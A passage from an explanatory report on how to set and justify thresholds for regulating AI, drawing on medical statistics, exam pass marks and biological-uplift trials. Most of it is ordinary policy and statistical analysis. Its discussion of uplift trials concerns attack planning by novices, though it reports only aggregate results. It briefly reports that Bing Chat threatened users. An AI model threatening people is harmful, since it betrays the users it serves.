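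If the bill keeps both conditions, Sacks is wrong about small start-ups. A firm with 30 employees and $5 million in revenue would be exempt whatever model it fine-tuned. His warning that the bill would "eventually" reach further is more plausible, because a successful start-up can pass $500 million in revenue while its models remain far behind the leaders. The framework adjusts that figure for inflation, but the AI industry is growing much faster than prices. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, the framework's scope provisions also don't specify whether a larger company that fine-tunes open models must count the original developer's training towards its own total.

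Sacks's factor of 100 is a good measure of how far 10^25 has fallen behind the frontier. Whether the threshold is too low depends on the law's purpose. If the law should cover only the leading models, 10^25 is now much too low. Anthropic says it wants to cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, and a model that poses such risks still poses them after a competitor builds a larger one. The company also expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall over time, which is a reason to set the threshold well below the frontier. It recommends that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, and that lawmakers later consider a threshold based on capabilities.

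With the second condition in place, the choice between 10^25 and 10^27 affects only wealthy companies whose largest models fall between the two. These companies can afford safety tests, which weakens the argument about cost. But the proposed duties are becoming heavier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that prompted Sacks's second attack, Amodei (2026) asks for risk assessments, audits, evaluators placed inside companies, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement by AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. A company slowed down unnecessarily could lose its place in the market, which is worse than wasting some money on an unneeded test.

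The charge of regulatory capture is hard to settle from the number alone. Anthropic's models would be covered at either level, so a lower threshold adds no burden for Anthropic and covers more of its competitors. That gives outsiders a reason to ask for the evidence behind 10^25. The framework bases its scope on the company's "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", but gives no test results or calculation to support the figure. Sacks's comparison with leading models also gives no evidence of how much compute makes a model dangerous.

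## What evidence can justify a threshold

Evidence for a compute threshold such as 10^25 operations, or for a pass mark or a hospital's alert level, would have to answer five questions:

1. Does the measure capture what it claims to? A hacking test made up of textbook questions may measure memory instead of the ability to break into a network.
2. Does the outcome get worse as the measure rises, and where? Epic's sepsis scores ranked patients so poorly that no alert level would have worked well.
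3. What do the two kinds of error cost? British police chiefs had good figures on both kinds, but outsiders could not see how they had weighed a missed match against a false one.
4. How uncertain is a score near the line? METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it could not show whether the model had passed a limit of 20 hours.
5. Does the result hold where people use the rule, and who rechecks it? The face-recognition system that Essex Police used found far fewer people on a watchlist in one test than in another at the same setting.

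A strong answer to one question can't make up for a weak answer to another. For example, if a test measures the wrong thing, a larger sample only makes that measurement more precise. Research alone can't settle the question about costs, because the answer depends partly on values.

A rule that works in one setting may fail in another because of details its users never see. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, tested a default in software that estimates how much a treatment helps different people. The default uses one part of the data to sort people into groups and another part to estimate the effect in each group. Across 7,500 datasets, it worked reasonably well when the effects were similar for everyone. When the effects differed a lot, the default could require up to 27% more data to reach the same accuracy. Hou and Fernández-Loría advise users to choose the setting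 by measuring how well it performs on their own problem.

### From costs to a cut-off

Suppose an evaluator estimates that a model has a probability *p* of doing serious harm if a company releases it without restrictions. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (restricting a harmless model) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (releasing a harmful one). Restricting the model is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Releasing it has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Restricting is the cheaper choice when:

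p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this reasoning in 1975 to help doctors decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. If a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 99), so the evaluator should act once the probability reaches 1%.

To turn that probability into a test score, the evaluator also needs to know how the chance of harm rises with the score. Suppose researchers have established that a model scoring 40 on a hacking test has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm, and that the chance rises tenfold with every 20 points.

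| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Restrict the model above this probability | Score at that probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 94 |
| 9 times | 10% | 80 |
| 99 times | 1% | 60 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 40 |

The test and the evidence are the same in every row, but the right cut-off ranges from 40 to 94. People who disagree about costs can still narrow the choice. If their estimates of the cost ratio range from 99 to 999, the right cut-off is between 40 and 60, and they can agree that 80 is too high.

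The formula can also show how an existing threshold weighs misses against false alarms. An evaluator who restricts models only when the probability of harm exceeds 20% is treating a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, whether or not anyone chose that ratio.

All of this depends on accurate probabilities. If a test reports half the true probability, an evaluator who means to act at 1% won't act until the true probability is 2%. Pauker and Kassirer could draw on records of earlier patients' outcomes. There are almost no such records for catastrophic harm from AI, so the second column of the table is much easier to fill in than the third.

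### How many clean trials it takes

A low cut-off is also hard to test against. Suppose a company wants to show that its filter almost never lets a dangerous request through. If each request has a probability *p* of getting past the filter, the chance that none of *n* requests does so is (1 − *p*)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

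The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one request gets through, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures.

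The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A tester who sends 30,000 slightly reworded versions of one request learns little about other requests. Attackers look for the kind of request that works and then repeat it, so a filter that fails once in 10,000 ordinary attempts may fail every time for someone who has found the weakness.

### A margin for measurement error

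Suppose researchers have established that a model becomes dangerous at a true ability of 60, but the test has a standard error of 5 points. A model's score will usually fall within 5 points of its true ability. If a company acts only when a model scores 60 or higher, it will miss a model with a true ability of exactly 60 half the time.

Acting at 52 instead reduces that chance to about 5%, but a harmless model with a true ability of 50 will then score 52 or more about one time in three. Using four times as many questions of the same kind reduces the standard error to 2.5 points. The company can then act at 56 with the same 5% chance of missing the dangerous model, and the harmless one will set off a false alarm less than 1% of the time.

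A margin calculated this way covers only random error. If the testers don't know how to get a model to perform at its full ability, every score will be too low, and repeating the test will not reveal the error. A margin must also allow for how much a model could improve before the next test, which was the purpose of Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer.

### How examination boards set pass marks

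Examination boards often can't measure the link between a score and later harm, so many use the Angoff method, in which judges estimate how a barely passing candidate would do on each question. The judges are typically experienced teachers or practitioners, who agree on a description of that candidate before making their estimates.

Most boards then add a second round. They show the judges how real candidates did on each question and how many would fail at the proposed mark, let them discuss their disagreements, and ask them to estimate again. The final pass mark is usually the average of these new estimates.

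The spread between judges shows roughly how much the pass mark depends on who was on the panel. Suppose five judges arrive at pass marks of 62, 66, 68, 71 and 73 out of 100. The average is 68, with a standard error of about 1.9, so a different panel of five could easily have chosen 66 or 70. With 20 judges who disagreed as much, the standard error would be about 1. Discussion usually reduces the spread, but the judges may have either corrected a misunderstanding or deferred to a confident colleague. A board that keeps the estimates from before the discussion can at least see how much they changed.

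The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations last revised in 2014, recommend that a test's developers document the reasons for a cut-off and the procedure used to set it. Developers should also report how precise scores are near the cut-off and estimate how many people would get the same result if they took the test again. If judges set the cut-off, the process should let them make reasonable use of their knowledge and experience. Where feasible, developers should use data on how scores relate to the relevant outcome. For professional licences, the pass mark should depend on what competent work requires, and a licensing board should not adjust it to control how many people pass.

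An AI company could follow most of these documentation rules now, but the Angoff method itself would be harder to apply. Its judges have to imagine a barely competent person, and they have taught or supervised many. Nobody has knowingly observed a model that is only just dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, so a panel asked to imagine one would have much less experience to draw on.

### How medical statisticians retired a rule of ten

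Medical researchers often use logistic regression to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will have a complication after surgery. The method estimates the probability of the outcome from variables like age and blood pressure. If few patients in the data had the outcome, the model may overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in those data and predicts badly for new patients.

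For many years researchers guarded against overfitting with a rule of thumb of at least ten events per variable, where an event is usually a patient who had the outcome. A model with eight variables would need 80 events, which takes 800 patients if one in ten has the outcome. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a 2014 checklist for reviewers, noted that researchers frequently recommended this minimum.

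Unlike many of the numbers in this field, the minimum of ten events per variable had research supporting it. In 1996, Peduzzi and colleagues ran simulations and found no major problem at ten or more. But a 2007 study found that severe problems occurred mainly at two to four events per variable, which suggested that ten was too cautious, and a 2011 study found substantial problems even above ten.

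van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion for binary logistic regression analysis*, investigated why the three studies disagreed. They simulated 465 scenarios, with 10,000 datasets in each, and compared the models' estimates with the true values.

They found that much of the disagreement could come from a few unusual datasets. If every patient over 70 in a small dataset has the outcome and nobody younger does, the estimated effect of age keeps growing until the software stops at an arbitrary large number. The earlier researchers had not dealt adequately with such datasets, and the way a researcher detects and removes them can determine the result. In one scenario, where the true value was about 1.4, the average error ranged from about 0.2 to more than 40 depending on the method.

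Accuracy also depended on more than the number of events per variable. With that number fixed, estimates became more accurate as the total number of patients grew, and less accurate when a variable had a stronger effect. A known statistical correction removed nearly all the bias even when events were few. Van Smeden and colleagues concluded that the evidence for the rule was weak. They did not propose another number because they had studied how accurately a model estimates each variable's effect, not how well it predicts.

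In 2019 Riley and colleagues published calculations to replace the rule. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, describe three requirements for a yes-or-no outcome:

1. The estimated effects should need shrinking by no more than 10% to correct for overfitting.
2. A standard measure of how well the model fits should fall by no more than 0.05 after an adjustment for overfitting.
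3. The data should give the average risk to within 5 percentage points.

The researcher calculates how many patients each requirement needs and uses the largest answer. Dhiman and colleagues give the example of a model with 19 parameters (the quantities it has to estimate) and an outcome that affects 18.5% of patients. The requirements call for 378, 488 and 232 patients, so the study needs 488. A reader can check the last of the three figures by hand:

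1.96² × 0.185 × 0.815 / 0.05² ≈ 232

The answer varies greatly between studies. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population-based risk of adverse pregnancy outcomes* involved estimating 118 parameters for a fairly rare outcome. *Development and validation of a prognostic model for the early identification of COVID-19 patients at risk of developing common long COVID symptoms* had only 12 parameters, but its expected predictive performance was weaker.

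| Study | Parameters | Patients needed | Events | Events per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 19 | 488 | 91 | 4.8 |
| Pregnancy | 118 | 12,196 | 927 | 7.9 |
| Long COVID | 12 | 1,006 | 222 | 18 |

The old rule would have required about twice as many events as necessary in the worked example and too few in the long COVID study.

The new calculations also contain conventional numbers, such as the 10% and the 5 percentage points, but each one describes a consequence that a researcher can judge. A hospital that needs to estimate the average risk to within 2 percentage points instead of 5 can put 0.02 into the formula above and find that it needs 1,448 patients. Statisticians have begun to test these calculations. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* compares the calculated sample sizes with simulations of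 models that predict very well.

Researchers have been slow to adopt the new calculations. Dhiman and colleagues reviewed 119 prediction studies published in July 2020, the year after the calculations appeared. Only nine gave any reason for their sample size. Of the 94 with enough information to check, 69 were too small by the new standard. Five studies met the rule of ten but not the new minimum, and seven did the reverse.

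Some researchers also misapply the old rule. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss in patients undergoing major upper gastrointestinal surgery* based its planned sample size on ten patients per variable instead of ten events. Only 18 of the 115 patients had the outcome, which left about three events for each of the six variables in the model. The researchers admitted the mistake and presented the model as exploratory.

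### From benchmark scores to what people can do

Several AI companies have a capability threshold for models that would give "significant" help to a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed definition and that it is still unclear how test results translate into risk. When the brief appeared, companies also measured the help against different baselines: OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used online resources from 2023, and Amazon used whatever was publicly available at the time. A model could therefore give significant help by one company's definition but not by another's.

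The easiest evidence to collect is a model's test score. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what went wrong in laboratory experiments. In April 2025, TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virologists averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists.

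Two studies published in February 2026 tested what people could do with such models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked either with access to several leading models or with only the internet. The 47 with technical backgrounds each worked under one condition. The other ten alternated between the two in a fixed order, which is weaker than random assignment but lets researchers compare each person's results under both.

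*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model steps in producing a virus. The researchers gave 77 of them access to leading models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks.

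| Test | With AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology test, o3 alone | 43.8% | 22.1% (virologists) |
| Virology test, novices | 27.7% | 5.1% (novices with internet only) |
| Core laboratory tasks, novices | 5.2% | 6.6% (novices with internet only) |

The virology score correctly suggested that models would help novices answer the same kind of question, though the novices did much worse than the model alone. But it did not predict success in the laboratory, where four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices don't know which questions to ask and can't recognise a wrong answer. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show how to handle equipment.

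Zhang and colleagues wrote that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, repeated the phrase. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. A company that states its threshold as a multiple would need to specify which ratio it means.

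### How much a null result can rule out

The laboratory trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 435 people in each group, nearly six times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

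Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If a company had set its threshold at three times, this would be fairly good evidence that the models were below it. If the threshold were two times, the result would be inconclusive. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

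Smaller trials give even less certain results. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which 20 novices planned part of a biological attack on paper, to test whether the company's model Beam gave more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The difference was not statistically significant, and the company concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The comparison alone can't support this conclusion, because both models could have helped equally. If ten people used each model and none succeeded, the true success rate with either model could still be as high as 26%. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small, used the study as only one input to its decision, and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

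### Thresholds inside an uplift trial

A trial can also fail to settle a decision because nobody said beforehand what result would count. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Amazon, reports a trial with criteria set in advance. The researchers recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group worked without AI, another used an unreleased model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped write.

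The main criterion required the model to raise a score by more than chance would explain and by at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met it. The developers then changed the model's training and its content filter, repeated the test, and found that the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

This addresses rechecking better than most of the cases described so far, but support for the cut-offs is mixed. Gupta and colleagues give no reason for choosing a tenth of the scale. They set some other cut-offs in discussion with experts, including a rule that the model had to give technical instructions for at least 70% of the plans. The share was between 96% and 98% in all four fields, so this cut-off could not distinguish the field that worried them from the others.

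For another cut-off, the researchers compared the plans' estimated chance of success in each field with the share of real past attacks that had succeeded. Using historical data is better than choosing a round number, but the records are limited. No biological attempt had caused 100 or more casualties, so the researchers used the four out of 89 that had caused at least ten. They also left out of this comparison the plans that people wrote without AI, which might have exceeded the cut-off too.

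Nobody carried out the plans, so the chances of success are experts' estimates. Even a perfect uplift trial would not fully answer the second question, because the harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack and what else stops them.

### When the answer goes out of date

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the laboratory trial that November, using participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on one task in which people had to choose the right materials before doing the practical work. In the original analysis, 56 people with AI were counted as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 went on to use the right materials with the right method, and 12 of those succeeded.

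This changes the explanation for the poor results. Twelve successes out of 56 (21%) would suggest that most people lacked the practical skill, but 12 out of 29 is 41%. Bad advice from the models seems to have been a large part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. We can't estimate from the reanalysis how much newer models would help, because people who received better advice might still fail at the bench.

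It does make the trial a poor basis for clearing a newer model. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

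## When to act on a threshold that has not been validated

A laboratory trial can take so long that newer models are available before it ends. Governments and companies that want only validated thresholds may therefore wait years and have to decide what to do in the meantime.

### The case against waiting

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too strict a standard of proof can stop the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of that evidence and have little reason to publish it. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat produced threats against some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes.

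A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that the nine earlier successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. As with clean trials of a safety filter, nine successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate of 28%.

Casper and colleagues also warn that people can use demands for evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco advised the US Congress to "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Members of Congress made a similar argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024. The similarity doesn't show that the later speakers were insincere. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), tobacco companies drowned out research that had already linked smoking to lung cancer. But much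 of the evidence about the worst harms people fear from AI doesn't exist yet, so the comparison is a better argument for collecting evidence than for any particular threshold.

Some researchers appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific consensus is no reason to postpone preventive measures against irreversible harm. But *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), which discusses whether AI systems might be able to suffer, points out that someone must still choose the probability at which precautions begin, which is itself a threshold. Nobody can apply the principle with confidence without being able to tell whether a system is above or below that probability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates how good the evidence is and which way it points, instead of assigning exact probabilities.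 It treats weak evidence as a reason for policies that produce more evidence.

### What an unsupported number can cost

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, takes the opposite view. Casper and colleagues report that he would depart from existing regulation only once people understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of other computer systems.

People who favour regulation can also object to unsupported numbers, because a number can give false assurance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's view that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It warns that policies that ignore how people will get around them can create a false sense of security and delay better ones. *Small models, big threats* (2026) gives examples of models below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations that people have misused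 or could misuse. Designing a deadly pathogen with AI might take very little computing power.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) adds that once a rule sorts systems into regulated and unregulated, institutions start to treat the two categories as real, however much the harms within each vary. An official might assume that someone has found a model below the threshold to be safe, when people have only counted its training operations.

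Early choices can also be hard to reverse. Bommasani and colleagues describe how the internet's designers built it for a small group of trusted users, which left security weaknesses that remained when it became a commercial network. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the connected machines, and within a day it had compromised 5% to 10% of them. Bommasani and colleagues use this history to argue for building in safety early. It is equally a reason to choose the first threshold carefully, since a bad one can also last.

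The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both positions allow a government to require a report based on a weakly supported threshold. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, which produce information. Bommasani and 16 others, whose 2024 article they criticise, asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policy.

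### Gathering evidence while acting

Casper and colleagues list 15 policies that would produce evidence, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine and the US only one, a government institute for AI safety. They answer complaints about the burden by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do some of the most demanding work. This argument is weaker for smaller companies that have made no such promise.

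Governor Newsom requested the California report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The report recommends many of the same measures and accepts a broad range of evidence, including simulations and comparisons with earlier technologies. It points out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

An incident-reporting scheme would require developers to report harmful incidents and let users report them voluntarily. The list of reportable incidents would start short and change as officials learned from the reports. Developers would have to file reports only when something went wrong, but the government would need staff to investigate. A US programme for reporting cyberattacks is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Companies may also fail to report incidents, as has happened with mandatory reporting of vaccine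 reactions.

California has since adopted part of this approach. SB 53 requires large developers whose models are trained with more than 10^26 operations to report regularly on catastrophic risk, so an unvalidated threshold now helps produce evidence.

Bommasani and colleagues also recommend matching the measure to the rule's purpose. A limit on revenue or staff can protect small firms, a test score can identify dangerous abilities, and the number of users can identify models that many people depend on. Lawmakers should also ask when the figure becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Bommasani and colleagues cite New York's experience as a warning that a rule may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them.

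### A report, a test or a ban

A threshold needs better answers to the five questions about its evidence when crossing it has heavier consequences. How good the answers need to be can differ a lot, as an example with invented costs shows. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage, and a regulator can attach one of three consequences to a compute threshold.

| Consequence of crossing the threshold | Cost per model | Share of the damage prevented | Worthwhile if the chance of harm exceeds |
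|---|---|---|---|
| The developer files a report | $100,000 | 5% | 0.02% |
| The developer must test the model and fix what it finds | $5 million | 50% | 0.1% |
| The developer may not release the model | $1 billion | 100% | 10% |

The last column is the cost divided by the damage prevented. For tests, this is $5 million / ($10 billion × 50%), or 0.1%.

Suppose researchers can say only that a model above the threshold has between a 0.2% and a 5% chance of causing the damage. That estimate is far too vague to show that the threshold is in the right place, but reports and tests are worthwhile at every value in the range, while a ban isn't worthwhile at any of them. Because tests would already prevent half of the damage, a ban would be better than testing only if the chance of harm exceeded about 20%.

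Mistakes also become more expensive as the required action becomes stricter. In the median forecast by Kumar and Manning, 84 more models will exceed 10^25 operations than 10^26 by the end of 2028. If a regulator chose the lower threshold and none of those 84 models was dangerous, the mistake would cost $8.4 million if the rule required reports, $420 million if it required tests and $84 billion if it banned the models.

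A threshold can also be used to exempt the models below it from testing. Skipping the tests saves $5 million per model, which is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 0.1%. Showing this from experience alone would take about 3,000 models released without harm. A threshold can therefore be good enough to justify testing large models but not nearly good enough to justify exempting small ones.

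These results depend on the assumed damage. If a dangerous model would cause $1 trillion of damage instead of $10 billion, a ban would be better than tests whenever the chance of harm exceeded about 0.2%, which is the bottom of the researchers' range. The same evidence can therefore lead someone who expects a catastrophe to support a ban and someone else to support only tests. But the table also assumes that a ban prevents all the damage. A ban would prevent much less if a developer in another country released a similar model a few months later.

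The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would place fairly heavy demands on developers above a threshold of 10^26 operations. They would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the model's adjustable values). A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests, so its main requirement is closer to testing than to a ban. But handing over its most valuable secrets could harm a company far more than an ordinary test would.

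Attaching a severe consequence to a threshold can also distort the measurement. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its safety policy was that crossing a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it. That incentive is weaker if a company only has to publish a report.

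### What a shared number is good for

Suppose a company announces that a score of 60 on a hacking test will trigger extra safeguards, and its next model scores 63. Anyone who knows the score can check whether the company added the safeguards. If the company had waited for the result before choosing a threshold, it could have chosen 65 and avoided them. A threshold of 58 or 62 would allow the same check, as long as the company committed to it beforehand.

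*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a paper on auditing hiring software, calls adjusting thresholds until the results look right "threshold-shopping". Its own method allows a strict threshold for publication and a relaxed one for executives. On one measure, a difference of 3% would pass only under the relaxed threshold, so the paper requires auditors to choose thresholds separately from running the test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends that evaluators agree on thresholds while designing an evaluation.

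If several companies use the same threshold, outsiders can also compare the companies. This works only if people can tell which side of the threshold a model is on. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its capability thresholds, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and other developers to act. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that this had mostly not happened. The thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and a company unsure whether its own model had crossed one could not make a strong case to others.

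A common threshold has benefits, such as making companies easier to compare, but these are the same whether they all use 50 or all use 70. A regulator choosing between two values can therefore ignore these benefits and ask which value sorts models better.

Another reason to keep a threshold already in use is that changing it costs money. Suppose a better threshold would save $20 million a year in needless tests and avoidable harm, and companies would have to spend $50 million once to adapt. The change would pay for itself in two and a half years. The cost of switching is a good reason not to change a threshold every few months, but it hardly justifies keeping a clearly worse one for a decade.

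### Keeping a provisional number provisional

A regulator or company that adopts an unvalidated threshold can make it easier to correct later, most simply by recording the reason for it. The European Commission did this for its threshold of 10^23 operations, so outsiders can check the calculation and notice if it no longer holds. The 2023 executive order gave no reason for its threshold of 10^26, so nobody could tell what evidence would show that it was wrong.

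Another option is a rebuttable presumption, a rule that applies until someone shows that it shouldn't. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations pose systemic risk, but a company can argue that its model does not. Anthropic did something similar in May 2025, when it adopted biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it was sure they were needed. It said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. By February 2026 it still could not tell, and the safeguards remained. Anthropic described their cost as reasonable, but a ban that lasted as long for the same reason would be much harder to defend.

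Anthropic's announcement also said what finding would change the company's decision, though it didn't specify a test score. None of the laws that use 10^25 or 10^26 says what result would change the number. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a formula that would lower the threshold as models improved, but lawmakers did not adopt it.

Someone also has to be responsible for the threshold. For British police face searches, one chief constable sets it for all forces. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who, according to GovAI, oversees compliance with the company's policy. The person or body responsible also needs the power to change the threshold. The European Commission can change its compute threshold, but the California department that reviews SB 53's definitions cannot change them.

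An expiry date would force people to reconsider a threshold even if its owner did nothing. None of the AI laws, bills and company policies discussed here gives a threshold its own expiry date. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes close, because its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. But if the largest training run kept growing fourfold a year, it would be about 16,000 times as large by then. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition sooner, but the 10^26 threshold would stay unless Congress enacted the change by joint resolution.

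An expiry date on the threshold itself would instead require its supporters to defend it again. But a divided legislature could let a useful rule lapse by accident. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by naming a fallback. For example, once the threshold expires, developers might still have to file reports but no longer need permission to release a model.

Changing a threshold can also reduce trust in the company that set it. GovAI reports that some people lost confidence in Anthropic's commitments when it dropped its promise to pause, because the company had made the promise appear more binding than it was. A company can reduce this problem by stating, before it sees any test results, that a threshold is provisional and what would lead it to revise the threshold. Otherwise, outsiders can't distinguish a planned revision from one made to get a preferred result.
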